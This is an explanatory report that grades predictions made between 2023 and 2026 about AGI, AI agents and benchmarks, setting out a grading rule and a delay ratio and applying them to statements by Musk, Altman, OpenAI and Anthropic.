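# AI forecasts from 2023 to 2026 that proved too aggressive

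## How to tell when an AI forecast was too aggressive

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasts are predictions of what AI systems will be able to do by some date, or how widely people and firms will use them. The practice is about as old as the field. Alan Turing made a forecast about conversing machines in 1950. Forecasting spread well beyond researchers after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next four years, company heads, market analysts, scenario writers and crowds on forecasting websites predicted when programming would be automated, when robots would become useful, and when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work, though definitions vary) would arrive. Many of the predicted dates have now passed.

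A forecast is an overprediction if the development came later, or was smaller, than predicted. An underprediction is the opposite. Sometimes checking the date is enough to tell, but more often people disagree about whether the speaker was making a forecast at all and what the words covered.

### Forecasts, targets, scenarios and probabilities

An organisation's target differs from a forecast of what will happen, because managers often set targets higher than they expect to reach. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, set a goal of one billion AI agents on the company's Agentforce product by the end of 2025. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) The company fell far short. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a public list of failed predictions, counts this as a miss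 on the stated number and date but describes it as a corporate goal. That seems right, because Salesforce did miss the goal, but the miss is weak evidence about what Benioff expected.

A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail. The best known from these years is *AI 2027*, which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One of its writers, Eli Lifland, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, while detailed ones let people work through specific possibilities, even unlikely ones. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 35% chance of coming true. Grading a scenario as a single claim therefore makes little sense, though its dated predictions can still be right or wrong.

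Readers also confuse the year a forecaster thinks most likely with the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance. Suppose someone puts a 10% chance on an event in 2026, 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028 and 10% on 2029, with the rest on later years or never. The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027. The median, when the running total reaches 50%, falls in the middle of 2029. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project criticizes press reports for comparing the group's old mode with its new median, which made its change of mind look larger than it was.

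One outcome cannot show that a 30% forecast was wrong. In the invented example, the forecaster gave a 30% chance that the event would happen by the end of 2027, and therefore a 70% chance that it would not. Either result is consistent with that forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* records a real case in which the less likely result occurred. In the AI Digest's survey about 2025, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical and biological risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it.

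A forecaster's record over many outcomes can show whether their probabilities were too high. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, roughly 30% of the events they give a 30% chance happen. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts. An event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. If an event fails to happen, a 30% forecast scores 0.09 and a 90% forecast scores 0.81, nine times as much. Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI itself this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, points out that the field lacks the resolved forecasts that calibration requires. It recommends that governments use AGI forecasts as defence planners use contingencies, as situations to prepare for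 whatever their exact odds.

### The grading rule

Five facts decide whether a dated forecast was too aggressive:

1. the exact words;
2. the date on which the speaker said them;
3. the deadline they set;
4. the state of the world at that deadline;
5. the date on which the event came later, if it has.

The first step is to check the forecast's exact wording, because small changes in wording can move the predicted date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A paraphrase that confuses the two changes the forecast by 69 years.

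In this report, the deadline for a forecast about something happening "in 2025" is 31 December 2025. "Within six months" counts from the day the speaker said it, and the deadline for a range, such as three to six months, is the later end. "Soon" sets no deadline, so a forecast that something will happen soon can't be counted as met or missed. A forecast whose deadline falls after 6 December 2026 is still open, even if it looks unlikely to come true.

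A forecast that comes true late is still a miss, but it shows that the forecaster was early rather than wrong about the direction. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, defends its strict grading by arguing that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast." In 2023 it predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It marked the prediction a miss in 2024, though it came true soon afterwards.

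### The delay ratio

Some misses are a matter of weeks and others of years, so it helps to have a number. The delay ratio divides the time an event took by the time the forecast allowed, counting both from the day of the forecast:

delay ratio = (date of arrival − date of forecast) ÷ (deadline − date of forecast)

If someone predicts an event within twelve months and it takes eighteen, the ratio of actual to predicted time is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the event happened on the deadline, and a ratio below 1 means it happened early.

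If an event has still not happened, its ratio of actual to forecast time has only a lower bound. For example, if a forecast from 6 December 2024 allowed one year and the event had not happened by 6 December 2026, the ratio is at least 2, and that lower bound keeps rising until the event happens. Averaging only the cases that eventually came true would leave out the longest delays and make forecasters look more accurate than they were.

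The ratio also exaggerates misses on short deadlines. A one-month forecast that comes true a month late has a ratio of 2, while a ten-year forecast that comes true a year late has a ratio of 1.1, even though the second delay is twelve times as long. An assessment should therefore give the length of the delay alongside the ratio.

When a quantity is still climbing towards its forecast value, it is better to compare its pace with the predicted pace. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares each quantity's pace with the scenario's and estimates that progress overall was about 65% as fast as predicted. If that pace held, the delay ratio would be about 1.5.

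### Capability, deployment and the usual measures

Capability is what an AI system can do when tested. Deployment is how widely people and firms use it regularly. Sarma and colleagues add a further stage, when effects appear in productivity, labour markets or national security, and they note that the gaps between stages can be long. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to gain much productivity from electricity. Software can spread faster, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users within two months. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

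Confusing what AI can do with its effect on jobs leads to bad grades as well as bad forecasts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), another public scorecard, marks this forecast as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. That grade is fair for Hinton's advice about training, but the number of radiologists doesn't show whether a machine reads scans better than they do.

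Most capability forecasts from these years refer to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which developers score AI systems. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 programming problems drawn from real bug reports and requests in Python projects and checked for errors by human reviewers. OpenAI published it in August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*), and the best score was 80.9% at the end of 2025. By February 2026, OpenAI was advising developers to stop using it because of growing contamination, meaning that test material had entered the models' training data (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). On the recommended successor, SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*.

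FrontierMath is a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI reports that the best score was 2% in late 2024, until OpenAI's o3 model scored 24%, and that the best score had reached 40.7% by the end of 2025.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines an AI agent's time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task the agent should complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model spends working. In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at 50% reliability, which means it should complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert that long. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

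The measures used to grade AI forecasts can change before the forecasts come due. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models that METR had measured under both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its method. If one model's time horizon was twice another's under version 1.0, it was about 2.3 times as long under version 1.1, although with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from just over 2 to about 2.6. A forecast could therefore look more or less accurate without any model changing, so a grade should name the version it uses.

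### The 2022 tournament and the habit of underprediction

A period of underprediction is a run of years in which forecasters collectively expect slower progress than occurs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) traces the pattern back at least to 2021, when forecasters in a contest run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt expected too little progress on hard benchmarks. A larger group made the same mistake a year later.

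Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were domain experts, with knowledge of AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, meaning that a stated rule had settled them, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the answers with events. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had put on what then happened:

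| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A missed 30% forecast is not an error by itself, but these four count as errors because they all missed in the same direction. If the four outcomes had been independent, a superforecaster holding these probabilities would have given all of them together about three chances in 100,000. They were not independent, because the same advances in language models drove all four. But however closely they were linked, the chance of all four could not exceed that of the least likely one, which was 2.3%. For the domain experts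 the same ceiling is 8.6%, which is also low but is much weaker evidence of error.

The superforecasters were too cautious about AI in particular, not about technology in general. Both they and the domain experts were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The superforecasters also forecast well overall. Across the short-run questions, they were about as accurate as the experts, who were answering within their own fields. Still, four results from one tournament are a small sample, and the next batch of questions does not resolve until 2030.

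### Which predictions people collect

A list of famous misses can show what failed forecasts look like, but not how often forecasts fail. Keenable's list, for example, holds 29 predictions about AI and automation from 1950 to 2025, one for each named person. All of them had failed by 28 August 2026, because the list includes only predictions that failed.

Keenable calls its list curated rather than exhaustive, gives low confidence to entries with vague measures, and warns that the list mixes goals with forecasts. It also notes that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave a most likely date, not a promise. Only one of the twelve entries from 2016 onwards was too pessimistic. In that entry, the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected the press to be reporting the end of the deep-learning era by 2020.

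Few forecasts are recorded as too cautious, partly because of press coverage and partly because of when forecasts come due. A prediction of AGI by 2025 can be checked in 2025, but a prediction of AGI in 2060 can fail before then only if AGI comes early, and a remark that something is "decades away" seldom includes a date to check. So the forecasts settled at any given time tend to be those that expected fast progress. AI Forecast Ledger, which aims to log the loudest predictions, had settled five of its twelve by August 2026 and counted one as correct. Most of the other seven concern 2027 or later.

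Complete records of predictions are more useful than selected examples. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That makes 48% fully right, compared with 20% of the five settled cases in the ledger, though five cases are too few for a serious comparison. The report grades itself, but it published every prediction before the outcome was known.

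Some individuals also write down a set of forecasts and return to them later. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, recorded her forecasts for 2025 on 13 December 2024 and later reviewed them on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

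## Executives' claims that AGI would arrive by 2025 or 2026

Heads of AI companies often talked about AGI in these years, but they seldom gave a date that anyone could check. The clearest executive forecast of AGI to have come due is an April 2024 guess by Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and founded the AI company xAI in 2023.

### Elon Musk's guess for the end of 2025

On 8 April 2024, Musk spoke with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, on X, the social network Musk owns. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported his guess that there would be AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". He was less precise when asked about AGI, saying that if it means AI smarter than the smartest human, "it's probably next year, within two years" (HeraldLIVE, 2024). His answers therefore set two deadlines,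 31 December 2025 and 8 April 2026.

Musk based his forecast on hardware growth. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such forecasts, published a longer transcript in an open letter to Musk, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. In the transcript, Musk says that the hardware devoted to AI is growing tenfold every year, or perhaps every nine months, with many software breakthroughs on top. At that pace, the hardware would grow somewhere between 50-fold and 200-fold over the 21 months to the end of 2025. But Musk did not say how much hardware a system needs to outthink any one person, so the growth rate alone is not enough to predict a date.

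In Fortune (2025), Marcus traced the forecast to the scaling hypothesis, the idea that adding computing power to existing methods is enough to produce machine superintelligence. According to Mind Matters, Musk told an investment forum in Riyadh that AI was getting "10 times better each year" and would be 10,000 times better in four years. Marcus objected that Musk never said what he was measuring, and that OpenAI's own data did not show its o1 model to be 100 times better than the older GPT-4.

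Marcus also offered to bet $1 million that AI superior to the smartest individual people would not arrive by the end of 2025, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus wrote that Musk did not reply in the days that followed. Musk's staff did not answer when The Wall Street Journal asked about the bet. The silence is weak evidence about what Musk believed, because the sums were trivial for someone of his wealth and Marcus said that he would also have refused the bet in Musk's place.

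Marcus (2022) had already drafted a $100,000 bet against Musk in 2022, when Musk's date for AGI was 2029, and the offer grew to $500,000. Between 2022 and 2024, Musk brought his date forward by about four years. The 2029 forecast is still open and may prove more accurate than the later one.

The best evidence that Musk's 2025 forecast failed is that he later gave new dates. On 22 January 2026, three weeks after the deadline, he spoke with the investor Larry Fink at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to PPC Land. NDTV quoted him as saying that AI "smarter than any human" might arrive by the end of 2026, and "no later than next year". AI Forecast Ledger and Keenable both grade the 2025 forecast as missed. In a version of its list that counts statements instead of people, Keenable attributes six of 44 missed predictions to Musk, more than to anyone else, including a 2020 claim that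 AI would be "vastly smarter" than people within five years.

| Date of statement | Musk's claim | Deadline | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people within five years | 2025 | Missed |
| 2022 | AGI by 2029 | End of 2029 | Open |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person around the end of 2025 | 31 December 2025 | Missed |
| April 2024 | AGI within two years | 8 April 2026 | Missed |
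| January 2026 | AI smarter than any person no later than 2027 | 31 December 2027 | Open |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was made 20.8 months ahead. By 6 December 2026, 31.9 months had passed since the forecast, so if AI smarter than any one person still does not exist, the delay ratio is at least 1.5, or at least 1.3 using the two-year wording.

The shifting dates look worse than the ratio of 1.5, which is not a terrible miss. In April 2024, Musk predicted AGI within two years at most. In January 2026, more than 21 months later, he predicted it within 23 months at most. He also said in 2024 that AI's total computing would exceed that of all humans in five years, and in 2026 that AI would be smarter than all of humanity together in about five years. Those two claims are not quite the same, but the predicted wait was still about five years.

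### Proofs and cups of coffee

Whether the 2024 forecast has come true late depends on how literally one takes "smarter than any one human". Marcus took it to mean that AI could do any intellectual work that any person can do. A single counterexample would disprove the forecast on that reading, and he listed fourteen tasks that he doubted AI would manage by the end of 2025. Eleven were things ordinary people do, such as driving somewhere unfamiliar, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, learning a new video game within hours or writing a biography without inventing facts. The other three were writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries.

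In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to settle since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the mathematical world as in disarray over the proof. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but the result surely meets Marcus's standard for Nobel-level work, the item on his list that one might have expected AI to achieve last.

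Seven of the eleven everyday tasks need a body: two kinds of driving, mountain biking, housework, making coffee or breakfast, babysitting and caring for an elderly person. If "smarter" refers to thinking, failures at these tasks are poor evidence against Musk's forecast. In August 2026 he reportedly gave a narrower forecast that leaves them out, saying that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

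The remaining four tasks (video games, films, biographies and legal briefs) are fairer tests, because a person can do them at a desk. They also require reliability, which finding a proof does not test, because a mathematician can discard a thousand failed attempts and keep the one that works. A lawyer who files a brief with even one invented case is in trouble. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) said it was still unclear how well the model could do such advanced work in the real world without critical errors.

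Musk's phrase "any one human" applies to a system's weakest intellectual skill as much as its strongest. That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Allen (2026), in *Axios interview*, that models were becoming superhuman "in many of their capabilities". Because that describes many capabilities rather than all, Musk's 2024 forecast, taken literally, is still unmet, though by a far smaller margin than at its deadline.

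### What Sam Altman said about AGI

In a January 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", as Futurism reported. He was claiming to know a method and gave no date, though people often cite the sentence as a failed forecast. The closest he came to a dated forecast in the post was that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025.

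Fortune (2025) also reported that Altman thought superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was possible in "a few thousand days". Two to three thousand days is about five and a half to eight years, which would put it in the 2030s or shortly before. Later in January, rumours spread that OpenAI had already made the breakthrough in secret, and Altman asked his followers to lower their expectations.

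Altman's other statements from 2025 are mixed. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from the middle of that year, he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". He also predicted, correctly, that 2026 would likely bring systems that could work out novel insights. By September, he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, a later date than his rivals gave, according to *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Altman reportedly said in September 2026 that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence. That recollection fits his 2030 forecast better than his claim that superintelligence was "close".

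During 2026, Sam Altman went back and forth on whether AGI had arrived. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said many medium-sized breakthroughs were still needed. Both remarks appear in Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. In July he said AGI was very close and GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. In late August he said he expected the coming Astra model to invent things that mattered, and called this "a very AGI-like thing". Around the same time, he described AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten.

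Days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

Altman was more critical of his own judgement on deployment. According to the headline of Sina's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a long interview from August, he admitted that he had misjudged several things and that AI was not changing the world so fast. He had also been too cautious. In the July interview, he said that OpenAI had worried in early 2025 about whether revenue would keep up with its purchases of computing power, and that the worry now sounded absurd.

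### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman called AGI a "hugely overloaded" term and offered more specific goals instead. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported them as an AI research intern in 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said that OpenAI would rather define such a researcher than satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. He called the automated researcher a goal, but The Information described the dates given by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, as a very specific prediction of what OpenAI expected. Pachocki's dates were September 2026 for work at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for more advanced research.

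On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. As evidence it gave a measure of effort. According to Fortune (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August.

That figure alone does not establish the claim. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. A laboratory could raise it just by running more agents on work of doubtful value. A better test would give the system a sample of tasks that take a skilled researcher several days and have outsiders judge the results against those of actual interns.

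Critics also object that OpenAI judged its own success. It chose the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result, as Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) noted. The description may also have become easier to satisfy. In March 2026, the plan was for "an autonomous AI research intern", according to Arnett's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), whereas the September definition has the system working under human direction. Human interns also work under direction, though, so the later wording is a reasonable description of what they do.

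The goal is best graded as met on time by OpenAI's own definition. The delay ratio is about 0.9, measured from Altman's statement of 28 October 2025 to a deadline at the end of September 2026. The grade would have to change if outside testing later showed that the system fell short of the definition. For now, the intern forecast is not an overprediction, and the automated researcher forecast remains open until March 2028.

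### Anthropic's dates for "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing. It can use everything a remote worker can, including text, audio, video and the internet. It can carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies at once, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

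Amodei wrote that such a system could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. He said only that 2026 was possible, so the absence of such a system by the end of that year would not prove him wrong. In March 2025, Anthropic made a firmer forecast, telling the US government that it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast is still open, and its period ends on 31 March 2027 if "early 2027" means the first quarter.

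Each part of the definition can be compared with what AI has done so far. The Riemann proof goes beyond what most prizewinning scientists could do in mathematics, but the definition requires that level in most fields. It also requires weeks of independent work, while OpenAI claims only that its intern can handle tasks of a few days under human direction.

Anthropic has also slowed its own work. Landymore reports that in an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei warned that AI could be close to building better versions of itself without human involvement. He announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The reasons were the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. If powerful AI has not arrived by the end of March, the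 delay might be part of the explanation, but the forecast would still be wrong about the date, because Anthropic made no exception in it for delays caused by its own caution.

### Whether the definition decides the grade

Musk, who gave 2025 as the date for AGI, defined it as "smarter than the smartest human", and by his own later statement nothing had met that definition. Defenders of AGI forecasts sometimes argue that the predicted technology did arrive and that critics raise the standard to avoid calling it AGI. That defence fails for Musk's date because he set the standard himself.

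Brockman's claim about Astra is hard to grade. OpenAI used to describe AGI as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Testing that would require listing the kinds of paid work, weighting them by value and comparing the system with people on each. OpenAI's demonstrations showed Astra formatting a legal contract, building a 3D game, drafting a tax return and booking a tennis court. Those tasks show range, but they do not show that it beats people at most paid work. Brockman may be right under a looser definition, but he did not offer one, so the forecast cannot be graded, and that does not count in its favor.

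Some definitions of AGI, even if everyone accepted them, would lead to odd judgments about whether a forecast came true. Microsoft reportedly defines AGI as a system that can generate $100 billion in profits, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’* (January 2025). A narrow but very profitable product could meet that definition, and a system that proved great theorems at a loss would not.

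The remedy is to agree on the test before anyone knows the answer. Marcus has done this in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes the terms. The bet uses the tasks from Marcus's earlier bet proposals, except those that depend on advances in hardware. A task can count as feasible even if no company has built a product for it, provided the cost is modest, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. There will still be room for argument about borderline cases, but neither bettor can change the test in December 2027.

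### The charge of commercial motive

Many critics think executives forecast AGI because doing so helps them raise money. Futurism observed that Altman's January 2025 claim fitted OpenAI's business case that it could build economically compelling AI if investors supplied more money and computing power. Musk had similar reasons when he made his guess in April 2024. xAI was about to train a new version of its chatbot Grok, and he complained in the same interview about a shortage of advanced chips.

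OpenAI also had a contractual interest in how AGI was defined. The Verge reported that deals made in 2023 bound OpenAI to exclusivity terms with Microsoft until OpenAI officially declared that it had achieved AGI. A lower standard for AGI could therefore have freed OpenAI from those terms sooner, although a $100 billion profit test would have prevented this.

Altman replies that he would put safety ahead of money. In September 2026 he said he would have no trouble standing up to investors if OpenAI needed to pause or stop development (Shontell, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*). He called OpenAI's planned stock-market listing "ill-timed" given the safety concerns, and said it would not happen before 2027. Amodei's postponement is more persuasive, because a company in a race gives something up when it starts training six weeks late.

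These replies concern what executives would do with dangerous technology in late 2026. They do not settle whether a wish for funding influenced what the same people said in 2024 and 2025, since a person can be sincere about safety and still too optimistic about dates. A fundraising motive also doesn't make a forecast wrong. Altman's talk of AGI and his promise of a research intern served the same fundraising, and although he put no date on the AGI claim, he did set one for the intern, which OpenAI says arrived three weeks early.

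## The prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

In the January 2025 blog post in which he said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Sam Altman also wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year, and that they might "materially change the output of companies". Marginal Revolution's *The Intelligence Revolution* (2025) reproduced the passage. Altman worded the forecast about agents cautiously, with "may", though he was "pretty confident" about what people would see over the next few years.

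Press reports made the forecast sound more certain than the post did. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*, which dates the post to 6 January 2025, opened by reporting that agents "will" join the workforce and quoted the post's "may" a paragraph later. AI Forecast Ledger also omits the "may" in its heading, "AI agents join the workforce in 2025", and grades the forecast as missed.

Other executives hedged less than Altman. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport quotes Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, as saying that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from being very smart to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff of Salesforce spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

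We can still ask whether agents joined the workforce in 2025, even though Altman said only that they "may", which no outcome could prove false. Newport takes "join the workforce" to mean that a manager could assign a project to an agent much as they would to an employee. That reading is fair, and it sets a much higher standard than the errands Weil described. Altman's second clause, about the output of companies, sets a higher standard still.

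### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released its first general-purpose agent, Operator, later that January. It used a web browser by processing screenshots of the page and then clicking, scrolling or typing. At first, only American subscribers to the $200-a-month plan could use it. In July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator with its web-research tool to make ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and produce spreadsheets and slides.

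A product that attempted Weil's errands did exist in 2025, but it often failed at them. Newport describes a case in which ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. This is only one anecdote, but tests on paid work, described below, had similar results. The *AI 2027* scenario had forecast that the agents of 2025 would be unreliable, which was closer to the outcome than Weil's prediction.

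### Why success in programming did not carry over

According to Newport, agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become very good at multi-step programming tasks, and people in the industry assumed that the same skill would soon extend to other office work. But he said that no equivalent of Claude Code appeared for other occupations in 2025, and he concluded that nobody yet knew how to build the promised digital employees.

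Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released its Codex agent that May, both after Altman's post. Newport is therefore wrong to say that these coding agents had matured in the years before 2025. Altman named the right year for programming, the one occupation in which agents clearly did arrive.

Newport is right that other work lagged, probably in part because mistakes in programming are easy to detect. A programmer's agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, but an agent laying out a brochure gets no error message when the layout is bad. Programming is also mostly text, which language models handle best, while much other office work requires operating software through a screen.

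Gary Marcus was more pessimistic. He told Newport that the language models underneath these agents would never deliver on the promises, and that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". Newport thinks Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, implicitly agreed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in late 2025, Karpathy complained of "overpredictions going on in the industry" and said "the Decade of the Agent" was a better description than the year of the agent.

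But Marcus expected the approach to fail, whereas Karpathy expected it to succeed, but slowly. Agents' results on paid work in 2026 count against Marcus's "never". They don't yet settle whether Karpathy's decade was too long, because it started in 2025 and has nine years left, and because he was talking about agents in general rather than any single test.

### How small errors add up

An agent can look impressive in a demonstration and still fail at a job, for the same reason that a scenario with many likely steps will probably not come true in full. Suppose that a job has *n* steps, that every step must go right, and that the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happened before. Then:

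chance of finishing the job = *p* × *p* × … × *p* (*n* times) = *pⁿ*

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds at a 50-step job about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Booking a hotel room can take dozens of clicks and entries.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

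An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about a third of its 50-step jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.8% of the time finishes nine in ten. A ten-step demonstration hardly distinguishes the two, which may be one reason why people who had seen good demonstrations in early 2025 expected too much. For the same reason, agents can seem stuck for a long time and then improve quickly as their error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%.

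An early mistake can also spoil later work that the agent does correctly. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* gives the example of an agent building next year's budget from this year's accounts. If the agent misreads the current rate of spending on one line, every projection that uses that number is wrong, even if the arithmetic is correct.

The formula leaves out recovery, however. People often make mistakes in long jobs and still finish them, because they notice the mistakes and correct them. If an agent with 98% reliability catches and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective reliability is 99%, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 36% to 61%. If it repairs four in five, the chance is about 82%. Anthropic says that Fable 5 checks its results as it works, so it can catch the misread budget figure partway through. Anthropic is describing its own product,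 but error recovery is the right thing to try to improve.

The formula also treats all steps as equally hard and all failures as independent. ChatGPT agent's trouble with the drop-down menu fits neither assumption, because the agent got stuck on a single step and the same weakness made every retry fail. On the other hand, many small mistakes do no harm to the finished work. The 36% figure illustrates how quickly reliability can fall and isn't an estimate for any real agent.

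### Agents on paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, comes closer than most benchmarks to Newport's idea of handing an agent a project. It contains 240 projects, most of them samples of past work bought from freelancers on the website Upwork. They include product design, architecture, animation, audio editing, data analysis and video games. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The largest took more than 100 hours, and some cost more than $10,000.

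The agent receives the client's brief and the necessary files, and has to deliver finished work. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, although a high rate of agreement is easy to reach when almost all the work fails.

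In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. ChatGPT agent's rate was 1.3%, or about three projects. At the prices the freelancers had charged, it would have earned $520 out of a possible $143,991. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36%, and corrupted or empty files in about 18%. Some agents delivered eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes. The agents did best at audio editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

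Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents being unable to check their work and fix mistakes, especially when checking meant looking at a building plan or playing a game. Having to operate a computer through the screen may also have contributed. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects using typed commands and 0.8% using the screen, but that gap is only about two projects, so it is weak evidence by itself.

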